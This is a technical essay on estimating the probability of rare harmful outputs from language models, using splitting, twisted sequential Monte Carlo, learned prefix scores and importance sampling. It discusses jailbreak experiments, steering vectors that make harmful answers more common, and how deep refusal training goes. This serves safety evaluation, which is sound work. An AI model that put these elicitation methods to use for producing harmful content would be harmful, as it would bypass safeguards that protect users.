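The training data are prefixes with a label y, which is 1 if the finished output falls in the event and 0 if it doesn't. The network reads the prefix x and returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

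−y log f(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))

The first term applies only to prefixes that ended in harm, and the second only to those that ended harmlessly. Each is large when the network gave the actual outcome a low probability. For a prefix with value v, the label is 1 with probability v, so the expected loss is −v log f − (1 − v) log(1 − f), which is smallest when f = v. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* lists this loss, under the name FUDGE, as one of several ways to learn a twist function.

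The prefixes can come from anywhere, including another model or a person, and their source determines the kinds of prefixes on which the network becomes accurate. The continuations have to come from the model under study, because they determine which probability the network learns.

Other researchers use the squared error (y − f(x))² instead. It has the same minimum but gives little weight to errors in small values. Suppose a network returns 10⁻⁵ for a prefix whose value is 10⁻³, and 0.49 for another whose value is 0.5. The first estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, yet it adds only about a hundredth as much to the expected squared error as the second. It adds about 18 times as much as the second to the expected logarithmic loss. Splitting depends on ratios between small values, so the logarithmic loss suits it better.

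A network can also learn by comparing each prefix with its possible next steps. The prefix value is the average of the values one token later, so training can minimise

[log f(x) − log Σ P(u | x) f(xu)]²

The sum runs over every possible next token u, and the program holds the sum fixed while adjusting f(x). This passes information from the end of a text towards its start. Physicists use similar losses, and Pigeon and colleagues cite numerical evidence that taking logarithms gives better results. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so in their own loss they first add a small constant to the value. In physics, the average over next states must also be estimated from a few simulated steps, and the logarithm of such an estimate is too low on average. For text, a program can avoid this error by computing the sum exactly, if the network returns a value for every next token. Even an exact sum only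 spreads known outcomes to earlier prefixes, so it cannot supply a harmful outcome that is missing from the data.

### Contrastive twist learning

A twist function needs to get only the ratios between prefixes right. Zhao and colleagues train theirs by comparing two sets of prefixes of the same length t. Let σₜ(x) be the share of harmful outputs that begin with x, and πₜ(x) the share that the current twist ψ implies:

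σₜ(x) = P(x) v(x) / p

πₜ(x) = P(x) ψ(x) / Zₜ

P(x) is the probability that the model writes x, and Zₜ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The loss measures how far πₜ is from σₜ at every length:

loss = Σ σₜ(x) log(σₜ(x) / πₜ(x)), summed over all lengths t and all prefixes x

This sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences is zero only when ψ is proportional to the prefix value at each length. To reduce it, training moves the network's parameters in the direction

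(average of ∇ log ψ(x) over σₜ) − (average of ∇ log ψ(x) over πₜ)

Here ∇ log ψ(x) is the change in the parameters that raises log ψ(x) fastest. The first average raises the twist on prefixes of harmful outputs. The second lowers it on prefixes that the current twist makes likely, whether or not they lead to harm. The two cancel when the twist makes each prefix as likely as it is among harmful outputs.

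Suppose two prefixes are equally common and have values 0.01 and 0.0001. About 99% of the harmful outputs begin with the first. If the twist starts out equal for both, it implies a share of 50% each. If the network can set log ψ separately for each prefix, the first update raises it by 0.49 times the step size for the first prefix and lowers it by the same amount for the second. The changes continue until the first twist is 100 times the second.

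This loss penalises a twist heavily for giving almost no weight to a prefix that often leads to harm. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly to avoid twists that drop promising prefixes early. They also match each length separately, hoping to limit the damage from errors at early positions.

The program estimates both averages from samples. For the second, it draws prefixes from the model or from the twisted sampler and reweights them to match πₜ. The first is harder because estimating it requires harmful outputs. The program can either run the model and keep the outputs that fall in the event, or draw outputs with the current twist and weight them by their terminal scores. One harmful output supplies a positive example at every length, since the program can cut it anywhere. But if a batch contains no harmful output, all the weights are zero and the first average is undefined.

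### One harmful output in a million

If p = 10⁻⁶, a million ordinary outputs contain one harmful output on average, and 37% of such batches contain none. Collecting 100 harmful outputs takes about 10⁸ samples, which is already enough to estimate p by naive sampling with a relative error of 10%. Someone who wanted only that estimate would no longer need a network. Yang and colleagues therefore call training a scoring model a difficult rare-event problem in its own right.

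A low training loss does not show that a network has learned to predict harm. A network that ignores the text and returns 10⁻⁶ for every prefix has an average logarithmic loss of about 0.000015. Giving the few positive examples extra weight keeps the harmless ones from dominating the loss, but it adds no information. Cutting one harmful output at 20 positions gives 20 positive prefixes, but they all come from the same route to harm.

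Learning can fail well before an event becomes this rare. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) trained twists for toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, the small model that Liu and colleagues also used. Their target weights each story by a power of its toxicity, which is a number between 0 and 1. They drew exact samples from this target by generating ordinary stories and accepting each with a probability equal to its weight.

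| Power | Stories accepted | Average toxicity of accepted stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.913 |

When the power is 10, about one story in 1,700 is acceptable, which is hundreds of times more common than an event with probability 10⁻⁶. Even so, Kim and colleagues found contrastive learning difficult, at least with a small network as the twist.

### Learning on milder events first

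When positive training examples are rare, the usual solution is to learn in stages. If the terminal score is graded, a program can begin with a low threshold that one output in ten passes. It trains a prefix score to estimate the probability of passing, uses that score to produce many passing outputs, and selects those that also pass a higher threshold as positive examples for the next round.

Suppose an ordinary output is one tenth as likely to pass each threshold as the one before, and the program draws 10,000 outputs per round. In the first round, about 1,000 ordinary outputs pass. If the network learns perfectly, all the outputs in the second round pass the first threshold, and about 1,000 of them also pass the second, which an ordinary output passes with probability 10⁻². After six rounds and 60,000 outputs, the program has about 1,000 examples of an event with probability 10⁻⁶. Ordinary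 sampling would need about 10⁹ outputs to find as many.

This is the best case. In practice, each network is only approximate, and its errors affect which examples the next one sees. A binary event, such as whether an agent deleted a certain file, also has no lower threshold, so someone has to invent the milder events.

Four of the five researchers who ran the weighted-ensemble experiments had previously proposed Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, a method for rare events in language models. Liu and colleagues class it with the methods that learn a proposal. The comparison described earlier did not include this multilevel version, so it does not show how well learning in stages would have done.

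### Moving the model towards the target

Kim and colleagues instead keep the target fixed and change the model in stages. They first train a twist for the original model and use it to generate stories. They then fine-tune the model on these stories, which makes toxic stories more common, and train a new twist for the fine-tuned model. They can repeat this cycle as often as needed.

Without a correction, the target would change from round to round. The program therefore multiplies each story's weight by its probability under the original model and divides by its probability under the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning makes a story 50 times as likely, its weight falls by a factor of 50.

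Kim and colleagues used 100 particles in training and 50 in testing. The stories became more toxic with each round and approached the target's toxicity, even with few particles. They matched the target's toxicity and variety better than stories from two standard methods that fine-tune a model directly on the score. The researchers also measured the divergence between the target and the modified token probabilities, without copying prefixes. It fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after one round of fine-tuning, and only to 7.016 after a second.

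These tests measure the quality of the stories, not the error of a probability estimate. For splitting, the fine-tuned model would only help find training examples, and the prefix score would still have to predict what the original model will do.

### Alternating splitting and learning

Splitting can generate the examples used to train its own score function. Lucente and colleagues combined splitting with a learned committor, and Pigeon and colleagues describe a scheme for molecules that alternates between splitting and training. The scheme first trains a network on simulations near the initial state R and the final state P. Adaptive multilevel splitting then uses the network as its score to find paths between the two states. The program cuts all the paths, successful or not, into short segments and retrains the network on the appropriately weighted segments. It stops when the network's output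 at a fixed set of points barely changes from one round to the next.

The scheme needs no milder event, because the learned score supplies the intermediate levels. Pigeon and colleagues test it on a two-dimensional problem with a highly indirect path between the states, and describe the work as a contribution to method, not an attempt to handle high-dimensional systems. A language model's prefixes are far more varied than positions on a plane, so the test provides little evidence about how many rounds the scheme would need for text.

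The physical scheme also has an advantage at the start because it runs simulations from P as well as from R. For text, the closest equivalent is to take a harmful answer written by a person or another model, cut it at many positions, and let the model under study continue from each. The longest prefixes will often lead to harm, which gives the classifier positive labels at once. These labels are valid because the model under study writes the continuations. However, the classifier would learn mainly about prefixes that this model might almost never write.

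In training data from a splitting run, a prefix's label should be the total weight of its copies that end in harm, divided by the prefix's own weight. In the four-particle example at the start, prefixes A, B and C each had weight 1/4, and the program replaced them with two copies of weight 3/8. If the copy of A ends in harm, A's label is 3/8 divided by 1/4, or 1.5. B, which the program dropped, gets 0. Both labels look wrong on their own, but a prefix's label, averaged over the random draws, equals the prefix's value. Discarding B from the data would make the average label too high.

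Labels above 1 can destabilise the logarithmic loss. The program can avoid them by training on one segment at a time, as Pigeon and colleagues do, and using the network's output at the end of a segment as the label for that segment's start. The model draws every token freely between checkpoints, so the program can include all segments without correcting for later copying.

### When the milder event has different causes

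Staged learning assumes that prefixes likely to lead to the milder event are also likely to lead to the target. Suppose most outputs that pass the low threshold do so because they contain crude insults, while the most harmful outputs are calm, detailed instructions. The table gives invented figures for the two routes, with p = 10⁻⁶ in total.

| | Insults | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prefixes on this route | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
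| Chance of the milder event from such a prefix | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| Chance of the target event from such a prefix | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Contribution to p | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

A network that learns the milder event perfectly will give an insulting prefix a score 100 times as high as an instructional one, but the instructional prefix is 900 times as likely to lead to the target event. If the program copies prefixes in proportion to the learned value, about one particle in 10,000 will be on the instructional route, compared with ten in 10,000 under naive sampling. The next round then has almost no examples of the route that accounts for 90% of the harm. An estimate based on the insulting route alone would be a tenth of the true value.

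A twist can depend closely on the event it was trained for. In Liu and colleagues' rhinoceros test, the twist trained for a toxicity score of at least 5 gave an estimate 16.0% too low when the threshold was lowered to 4.5 after training, and 60.9% too low at 3.

Staged learning moves in the opposite direction, which is safer in one respect. A perfect sampler for the milder event can still produce every output in the target, because the target lies inside the milder event, whereas a perfect sampler for the target can never produce outputs that are only mildly harmful. But a target output may still be too rare to appear in the training data, as the instructional route shows. Keeping some ordinary outputs in every round, or reserving a group of particles for prefixes with low learned values, partly protects such routes.

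### Overconfident values

Giving a prefix a learned value that is much too low has the same effect as missing the prefix in the two-step example. Few particles follow that route, each with a large weight, and most runs underestimate the probability of harm.

Repeated training can make this worse. A route with a low learned value yields few examples, so the next network gets little data that could raise the value. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem for learned proposals, where updates can favour the routes a program has already found and make the others harder to discover. The weights in a batch can look stable because the outputs with very large weights are missing from it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the observed weights cannot show whether a method covers routes it has never found.

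This seems to have happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Their table of accepted stories gives an acceptance rate of 0.06% and an average toxicity of 0.913, which together imply that the original model's divergence from the target is at most about 6.5, assuming natural logarithms. All three learned samplers had divergences above 7, so without copying, each was further from the target than the original model, even though their stories were more toxic. This particular divergence rises steeply when a sampler makes some of the target's stories too rare, so the samplers probably concentrated on some kinds of toxic story at the expense of others. Copying prefixes can correct part of this, but only for routes that still have particles.

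A value of exactly zero is worse, because it removes a route. *Foresight* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that twisted sequential Monte Carlo is unbiased, provided that every intermediate twist is positive and the twists are fixed independently of the particles that produce the estimate. The safe procedure is therefore to finish training, freeze the network, and then estimate p with a new run. Adding a small constant to the network's output keeps it above zero and limits how strongly the program can neglect a prefix.

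### Counting the cost of training

As in the comparison with learned proposals, the result depends on whether the training samples count toward the total. Suppose training takes 5 million outputs and the finished score has a gain of 100. For p = 10⁻⁶, the table compares the total number of outputs needed.

| Relative error wanted | Naive sampling | Learned score, without training | Learned score, with training | Real saving |
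|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | 1 million | 6 million | 17 times |
| 50% | 4 million | 40,000 | 5.04 million | none |

Getting a rough estimate with this score takes more compute than naive sampling. Training may still be worthwhile if many prompts can share one network, so a fair comparison should include the number of estimates that share the training compute.

Running the network also takes time. A twist that changes token probabilities must score every candidate token at every position, and Kim and colleagues cite this as the reason for using a small network. Splitting needs a score only for the prefixes present at each checkpoint, so it can use a larger network. In the jailbreak experiments, Liu and colleagues report that the weighted ensemble took less time than the methods that learn a proposal, with comparable processor use, because it needs no training.

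### Learning backwards from the event

Some physical systems offer a way around the shortage of harmful examples. Fan and colleagues' method, Foresight-SMC, applies to reversible systems, in which a long simulation at equilibrium looks statistically the same when played backwards. Formally, if π(x) is the equilibrium probability of state x and K(x, y) the probability of moving from x to y, then

π(x) K(x, y) = π(y) K(y, x)

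The method starts simulations inside the rare set B and lets them run for a fixed number of steps. Many end up in the common set A. Read backwards, each of these is an exact sample of a path that starts in A and ends in B. If r is the fraction that end in A, the probability p of the rare transition satisfies

π(A) × p = π(B) × r

In one test on a small peptide, π(B)/π(A) is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, yet a large fraction of the simulations from B end in A. Training examples are therefore plentiful even though the forward event is extremely rare. A comparable method that learns from forward simulations received no training signal on the same peptide.

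Fan and colleagues use the reversed paths to train a proposal and a twist, which then run forwards from any chosen starting state. In a second test, the rare event was the formation of a droplet in a model of two phases of matter, with probabilities between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁶. With about the same total computation over 66 estimates, including training, Foresight-SMC had a typical error of about 7%, compared with about 34% for adaptive multilevel splitting. The learned proposal accounted for most of this improvement, and adding the twist raised the error to about 13%.

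For the peptide, where each path has 16,000 steps, the twist was necessary. The average absolute error in the logarithm of the probability was 0.13 with the twist and 1.26 without it. Splitting had errors of about 0.8, although it used less computation per estimate. When Fan and colleagues adjusted for computation per estimate on narrower sets of starting states, splitting was still 2.8 to 107 times less efficient. The peptide comparison doesn't count the computation used for training.

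Text generation isn't reversible. The model adds tokens to a prefix and never removes them, so it can move from x to xu but not back. There is also no equilibrium, because each output grows until it ends.

Going backwards through a finished text is easy, by deleting tokens from the end, but getting the finished texts is difficult. Foresight-SMC needs samples from B in their equilibrium proportions, which a simulation started inside B can often supply. For text, it would need harmful outputs in the proportions in which the model writes them, and collecting these is the original problem. Harmful texts from another source can't simply replace them, because their proportions would be wrong.

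The random walk described earlier, which cuts an output at a random position and rewrites the ending, could supply positive examples for contrastive twist learning if it starts from a harmful output and keeps only harmful texts. This walk is reversible, and if it runs long enough and can reach every harmful output, it visits them in the right proportions. But the chance of keeping a new ending equals the value of the prefix before the cut. Endings written after an early cut are almost always rejected, so the walk mostly rewrites the last part of the text and may never find a harmful output with a different opening. Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of the walk guided by target tokens, which found none of the rarer events in their test.

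## What happens when the last few tokens decide?

An event is late-decided if the prefix value is nearly the same for all prefixes until the last few tokens. Splitting cannot beat naive sampling on such an event, however good the score function is.

Suppose an AI agent is tidying up a software project, and its last command should delete the folder "build/cache". After the word "build", the model nearly always writes a slash. Once in a million runs, it writes a closing quotation mark instead, and the command deletes the whole build folder. Before that token, nothing distinguishes the runs that will go wrong from the others.

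A medical answer can fail in the same way. It might correctly explain how to treat a child's fever, then give the dose of paracetamol as 150 milligrams per kilogram instead of 15. Or a long, careful answer about combining two drugs might end with "safe" when almost every other sample ends with "unsafe".

Yang and colleagues note that rare events in text range from "abrupt, localized occurrences" to changes of meaning that build up over the whole output. The three examples are abrupt, but they are decided late only if the earlier text doesn't change the odds of the mistake, which it sometimes does.

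### Why a perfect score gives no gain

The variance formula given earlier holds when there are many particles, but Liu and colleagues prove an exact version for any number. This version averages, over repeated runs, the variance from copying and from the model's continuations. Each particle's continuation still counts in proportion to the square of its weight.

Now suppose that every prefix has value p at every checkpoint. Copying adds no variance, because replacing one prefix with another of the same value changes nothing. The segments before the last add none either, because the value is p at both ends of each. In the last segment the value goes from p to 0 or 1, which has variance p(1 − p). What remains is

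variance = p(1 − p) × (average of Σ w²)

The sum runs over the N particles that leave the last checkpoint. Their weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/N, and it equals 1/N only when all the weights are equal. The variance is therefore at least p(1 − p)/N, which is the variance of naive sampling.

A perfect score puts all the prefixes in one group, since they all have the same value. The weights then stay equal, and the method has the same variance as naive sampling. A meaningless score does worse, because it makes the weights unequal for no benefit. In the four-particle example at the start, two particles ended with weight 3/8 and two with 1/8. The squares of these weights sum to 5/16, compared with 1/4 for equal weights, so the gain for a late-decided event is 0.8.

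If m groups receive equal shares of the particles, the gain is 1/(m × Σ W²). With two groups that hold 99% and 1% of the probability, the gain is 0.51. With one group that holds 91% and nine that hold 1% each, it is 0.12. The gain cannot fall below 1/m, because only the weights after the last checkpoint matter and losses from earlier checkpoints do not add up.

The gain can be small even when the values differ. Suppose half the prefixes at the last checkpoint are three times as dangerous as the other half. With perfect knowledge of the values and the best division of particles, the gain is only 1.07. If that half is ten times as dangerous, the gain is 1.27. Large gains require a small set of prefixes that is far more dangerous than the rest.

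### How the rarity is divided

In the earlier two-step example, a fraction e of the prefixes is vulnerable, and each vulnerable prefix leads to harm with probability q. An exact score with the best shares then has a gain of very nearly 1/(e + q). In the table, p = eq stays at 10⁻⁶ while e decreases and q increases, which moves the rarity from the second step to the first.

| Share of vulnerable prefixes (e) | Chance of harm from each (q) | Gain |
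|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 99 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 500 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 99 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows the late-decided event. In the bottom row, the first half of the text determines whether the event happens, and splitting fails there too. The score perfectly identifies the prefixes that lead to the event, but the model writes one only once in a million attempts, and nothing before the checkpoint makes one more likely. Copying such a prefix doesn't help because its outcome is already certain.

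Splitting the same probability of 10⁻⁶ equally over more steps greatly reduces the variance. With an exact score after each step, the relative variance is about 10⁶/N for one step, about 2,000/N for two, and 297/N for three steps of 1/100 each. When the steps are unequal, the least likely one limits the gain. If its probability is r, the relative variance is at least (1 − r)/(rN), so the gain cannot exceed roughly r/p. For example, if one step has probability 10⁻⁵ and the others have a combined probability of 1/10, the gain is at most about 10.

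An output can have many positions where a mistake could happen without having many steps that lead up to it. Suppose a long answer contains 20 doses, and the model misprints each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸, regardless of the preceding text. The mistake can now happen anywhere in the text, and a perfect score reflects it immediately. The gain from splitting is still about 1, even with a checkpoint after every token, because each harmful output contains one sudden mistake after an ordinary prefix.

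Some of the rare-token events that Yang and colleagues studied may be of this kind, since a single token anywhere in the output is enough to produce one. If the probability of that token hardly depends on the preceding text, no score could have produced a gain. This may also explain the efficiency of 0.87 in their test of target log-probabilities.

### Systems that fail in one jump

*Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) says that splitting relies on rare events that arise as a sequence of less rare ones. In their proofs, Glasserman and colleagues restrict how a process can cross a level. In one of their queue models, the levels are further apart than the largest number of jobs that can arrive at a time, so the queue cannot skip a level. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that a process can in general jump over a level, and perhaps over the next one as well.

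*Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis* (Tuffin, 2015) describes systems where splitting works poorly for a related reason. Their components rarely break and are usually repaired quickly. The natural score is the set of broken components. But once a component breaks, the next event is almost certainly a repair, so the chance of reaching the next level is tiny wherever the levels are placed. Tuffin concludes that splitting cannot be made efficient for these systems.

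That conclusion is too strong if the comparison is with naive sampling. One of Tuffin's examples has six components of each of three types, and the system fails when fewer than two of any type still work. When the failure rates drop by a factor of ten or more, the probability of system failure drops by a factor of about 10,000, from 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. This fits a sequence of four rare steps, because the first breakdown is certain to happen eventually and four more must follow before the repairs catch up. At the lower failure rates, each step has a probability of about 0.002. If the steps were equal and the score exact, the relative variance would be about 2,000/N, compared with 6 × 10¹⁰/N for naive sampling.

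Splitting does not meet a stricter standard that Tuffin also describes, which requires the relative error to stay bounded however rare the event becomes. Each time the components become ten times as reliable, every step becomes ten times rarer and the program needs about ten times as many particles.

Tuffin's systems also allow failures to spread from one component to others. If a single breakdown could bring down the whole system at once, failure would take only one rare step, and splitting would be no better than naive sampling. The wrong folder path is a single-step failure of this kind.

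### No information, or information the score misses

A gain near 1 does not prove that an event is late-decided. The prefixes may differ greatly in value without the score reflecting it. Suppose a parent gives a child's weight as 44 pounds, and the medical answer begins by calling it 44 kilograms. The answer contains nothing harmful yet, so a harm classifier will probably rate this prefix like any other. But the child actually weighs about 20 kilograms, so this early mistake makes it likely that the dose at the end will be more than twice what it should be.

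L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a queueing system with the same problem. Customers pass through one queue and then a second, and the rare event is that the second queue grows very long before both are empty. The length of the second queue seems an obvious score, but it can make the variance larger than without splitting if the first queue is the slower one. In that case, the event usually happens when the first queue fills up and its customers then move to the second. The second queue grows only when a customer leaves the first, so runs that have just crossed a level tend to have a short first queue. The program copies these runs, and most of them empty out before they get much further.

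A better score fixes this, because the program can read the length of the first queue from the state. In a variant where the first queue is faster, the event has a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. A score based on the minimum number of arrivals and transfers still needed reduced the variance by a factor of about 12 million, while the score that used only the second queue did significantly worse.

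For some physical processes, a poor score is the only thing that can go wrong. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, study processes that move continuously, without jumps. When N is large, they prove under some regularity conditions that the variance of adaptive multilevel splitting lies between these limits:

p² ln(1/p) / N ≤ variance ≤ 2p(1 − p) / N

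Using the prefix value as the score reaches the lower limit, which for p = 10⁻⁶ means about 72,000 times less variance than naive sampling. At the upper limit, even the worst score gives at most twice the variance of naive sampling. That worst case arises when every path that reaches a level is already certain to reach the event or certain to miss it, and the score does not distinguish between them. A continuous process has no late-decided case, because its value has to pass through everything between 10⁻⁶ and 1.

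Text changes in jumps, so neither limit can be assumed. Randomly grouping toxic stories, with a weighted ensemble, gave a measured gain of 0.18, well below one half.

One quantity separates late decisions from missed information without using any score. Take an output that ended in harm, cut it at some position, and let the model write a new ending. The probability that the new ending is harmful too is

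(average of v(x)² over the model's prefixes) / p

This probability is p when the cut is at the very beginning and 1 when nothing is left to rewrite, and it never falls as the cut moves later. For a late-decided event, it stays at p until the last few tokens. In the two-step example, it equals q at the checkpoint, so the middle column of the table above lists it. Splitting can work well if the probability climbs from p to 1 in several moderate steps. If it does and the gain is still near 1, the problem is the score or how the program uses it.

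### Where do harmful outputs get decided?

The weighted-ensemble experiments provide some indirect evidence. Each particle that leaves the last checkpoint ends in the event with probability equal to its value, so the expected share of harmful outputs at the end is the mean value of those particles. For a late-decided event, this expected share is p, whichever prefixes the program copied.

The toxic stories were not decided late in this sense. For the cabinet prompt, about one ordinary story in 80,000 is toxic, but 97.3% of the final outputs were toxic when the program grouped prefixes by the classifier's score. Nearly all the particles that left the last checkpoint, at token 16 of 20, must therefore already have been almost certain to become toxic stories. This does not rule out that some ordinary stories turn toxic in their last four tokens, which most runs would miss.

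By contrast, answers to harmful requests were hardly more common with splitting than with naive sampling, so the particles that left the last checkpoint had an average value close to p. Either a late decision or groups that mix dangerous and harmless prefixes would produce this result.

The same experiments also suggest that the outcome isn't decided only at the end. By the last checkpoint, the method that began with hidden states was grouping by the classifier, like the method that used the classifier throughout. If the outcome were decided late, only the weights after that checkpoint would matter, and the two methods should have been about equally accurate. But the method that began with hidden states had the smaller error in all twelve comparisons. Some of the difference between a harmful and a harmless answer must therefore be settled much earlier, and the hidden states reflect part of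 it.

Work on moderation also suggests that harm is often likely before it is visible in the text. The Qwen3Guard report describes harmless-looking prefixes that usually led to unsafe or controversial text. But such findings concern harm that is common enough to collect, so we can infer little from them about a model that almost always gives good answers and makes one rare slip.

Liu and colleagues cite studies in which hidden states predict the safety of an answer from its first few tokens. These studies are also weak evidence here, because part of the predictions' accuracy may come from differences between requests.

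### Refusals, long answers and agents

For refusals, the gain from splitting depends heavily on how far into the answer the model's safety training has an effect. Suppose that training only changes the opening words, so that the model agrees to help once in a million attempts and then always gives the full instructions. The gain is then 1, as in the bottom row of the table. Now suppose that the model agrees once in a hundred attempts, that only one in a hundred of those answers continues without returning to a refusal, and that one in a hundred of those contains usable instructions. The overall probability is the same, but with an exact score after each step the gain is about 3,400. Splitting is therefore more useful for studying a model whose training can still make it refuse partway through an answer than one whose training affects only the first few words.

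A long answer gives the model more room to move towards harm in stages, but the length helps only if there are stages that a score can detect. An essay that gradually comes to endorse a dangerous idea has them, whereas a 50-page manual with one wrong number does not, because the harm arrives all at once.

Written reasoning before an answer may or may not provide intermediate steps for splitting. A sentence such as "I can skip the backup" may decide what follows, and if it appears without warning, it is a single jump. But if "I can skip" is already unusual and "the backup" is an unusual way to continue it, a checkpoint between them divides the rarity into two steps. A program that scores only completed sentences can't use that checkpoint, although its scores may be less noisy.

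An agent's actions often form natural steps. In the example of an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, splitting could gain a factor of about 500 if each action had probability 10⁻³. But if the agent's ordinary work already includes elevated permissions and deletions, whether it deletes important data may depend only on the path in the last command.

Real failures will probably include both kinds. Suppose that 80% of the harmful runs follow a recognisable series of bad decisions, and 20% are slips at the end of an ordinary run. However accurately the score tracks the bad decisions, the slips limit the gain to a factor of about 5, just as prefixes that a score has missed would. But a better score cannot raise this limit, so any improvement has to come from treating the last tokens differently.

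## What helps when prefixes reveal little?

Splitting fails on late-decided events because it has to wait for the model to sample a rare token. If the program can read the model's next-token probabilities, the smallest change to the method is to look up that token's probability instead of waiting. If the event doesn't allow this, the program can change the token probabilities, score only finished outputs, or split over something other than the output.

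### Summing over the deciding token

Yang and colleagues needed accurate reference probabilities for their rare-token events, so they derived an estimator that works even if no sample contains the event. Suppose the event is that a token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. If it does, it appears for the first time at exactly one position. Naive sampling therefore records

H = F₁ + F₂ + … + F_L

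where F_k is 1 if v first appears at position k, and 0 otherwise. Let x_k be the prefix just before position k. Given x_k, the average of F_k is P(v | x_k) if v has not appeared yet, and 0 if it has. The first-completion estimator replaces each F_k with this average:

Z = Σ P(v | x_k), summed over the positions k where x_k does not yet contain v

The model generates ordinary outputs, and the program averages Z over them. The estimate is unbiased because each term has the same average as the one it replaces. Every output contributes a positive amount, even if it doesn't contain v. The same outputs also give an estimate for every other token in the vocabulary.

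This sum suits late-decided events because it removes almost all the variance of naive sampling. If only the last token matters, that variance, p(1 − p), is the variance of the prefix values v(x) before that token plus the average of v(x)(1 − v(x)), which comes from drawing the token. The sum removes the second part, and for a late-decided event the first part is almost zero. In the earlier example of an answer with 20 doses, each misprinted with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸, a single ordinary answer gives almost exactly the right total of 10⁻⁶.

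The table shows how accurate Yang and colleagues' reference probabilities are for the rarest event of each kind. The last column gives the gain over naive sampling, calculated from the relative errors.

| Event | Probability | Outputs | Relative error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50, GPT-2 Small | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 0.74% | 4.5 million |
| One token in 10, Gemma-2 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 1.32% | 5.2 million |
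| Three tokens in a fixed order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 7.16% | 300 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 9.17% | 62 |

The first event would probably not occur even once in 1,024,000 naive samples, whose expected number of hits is 0.004.

These errors also show that splitting could have achieved little on the first event. The relative variance of Z is about 56, so some outputs are much more likely than others to contain the token. If the token could appear at only one position, and its probability there were log-normally distributed with this relative variance, even a perfect prefix score would give a gain of only about 2.7. This is a rough guide, because the token can actually appear at any of 50 positions.

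The gain is smaller for the three-token events because the sum covers only the last token, and the model still has to sample the other two. Splitting could help with those, and it is easy to combine with the sum. At every position, each particle that has not yet reached the event adds to the estimate its weight times the probability that the next token completes the event.

### When can a program check every token?

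The estimator requires checking, for every possible next token, whether that token would complete the event. If the event is the appearance of a target token, this takes one look-up. For the agent whose command should delete "build/cache", the program can look up the probability of a closing quotation mark after "build". If this probability is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ in half the runs and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the other half, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a relative error of 1.6%. Naive sampling would need about 4 billion runs to match it.

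The program must also recognise every token that completes the event. If the agent can delete the folder with a differently written command, a sum over quotation marks alone gives too low an estimate. This is worse than in splitting, where an incomplete target string only raises the variance. The program can correct the estimate by adding the share of runs that reach the event in some other way, but it then estimates that part by naive sampling.

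A neural harm classifier makes the sum impractical. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, checking every candidate at every position of a 256-token answer would take almost 13 million classifier calls. Most of these calls would also be meaningless, because harm is defined only for finished answers. An answer may give a tenfold overdose and correct it in the next sentence, so no unfinished answer definitely counts as harmful. Summing over only the final token avoids this problem, but that token is often a full stop or an end marker.

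Prefixes can reveal little even when the classifier is simple. In the profanity classifier that Yang and colleagues used, a later token with a negative weight can bring the running total back below the threshold. For these events, they counted hits among 512,000 ordinary outputs, which gave a relative error of 15% at a probability of 8.59 × 10⁻⁵.

If the program cannot sum over the deciding tokens, it can still sample them with fewer generated tokens by finishing each prefix many times. Suppose the last 4 tokens of a 256-token answer decide the outcome. The model writes 1,000 prefixes of 252 tokens and finishes each one 64 times. This produces 64,000 answers from 508,000 generated tokens, while the same number of independent answers would take 16.4 million. If all the prefixes have the same value, the estimate is as accurate as one from 64,000 independent answers. The classifier still has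 to score all 64,000 answers.

### Making the rare token more common

With importance sampling, the program samples outputs from a proposal model that makes the event more common, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The program scores only finished outputs, so it doesn't need to score prefixes or check every possible token.

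Angell and colleagues build their proposals from two sets of examples, one safe and one unsafe. They average the model's hidden activations over each set and use the difference as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector during generation makes harmful answers more common. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mix the steered and original models' probabilities at every token and return to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. They choose the multiple, the mixing weight and the number of tokens using a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for every request.

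They report that this matches naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But at that probability, their reference of 10,000 naive samples contains only one harmful answer on average. It contains none about 37% of the time, and the comparison leaves out those requests. The remaining reference estimates average about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so agreement with them confirms only the rough size of the probability.

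Switching from the proposal back to the original model partway through an output makes sense for refusals, which often depend on the opening words. When the event is decided late, switching back removes the benefit, because the original model then samples the deciding token with its usual tiny probability. It would work better to generate most of the output with the original model and switch to the proposal just before the decision.

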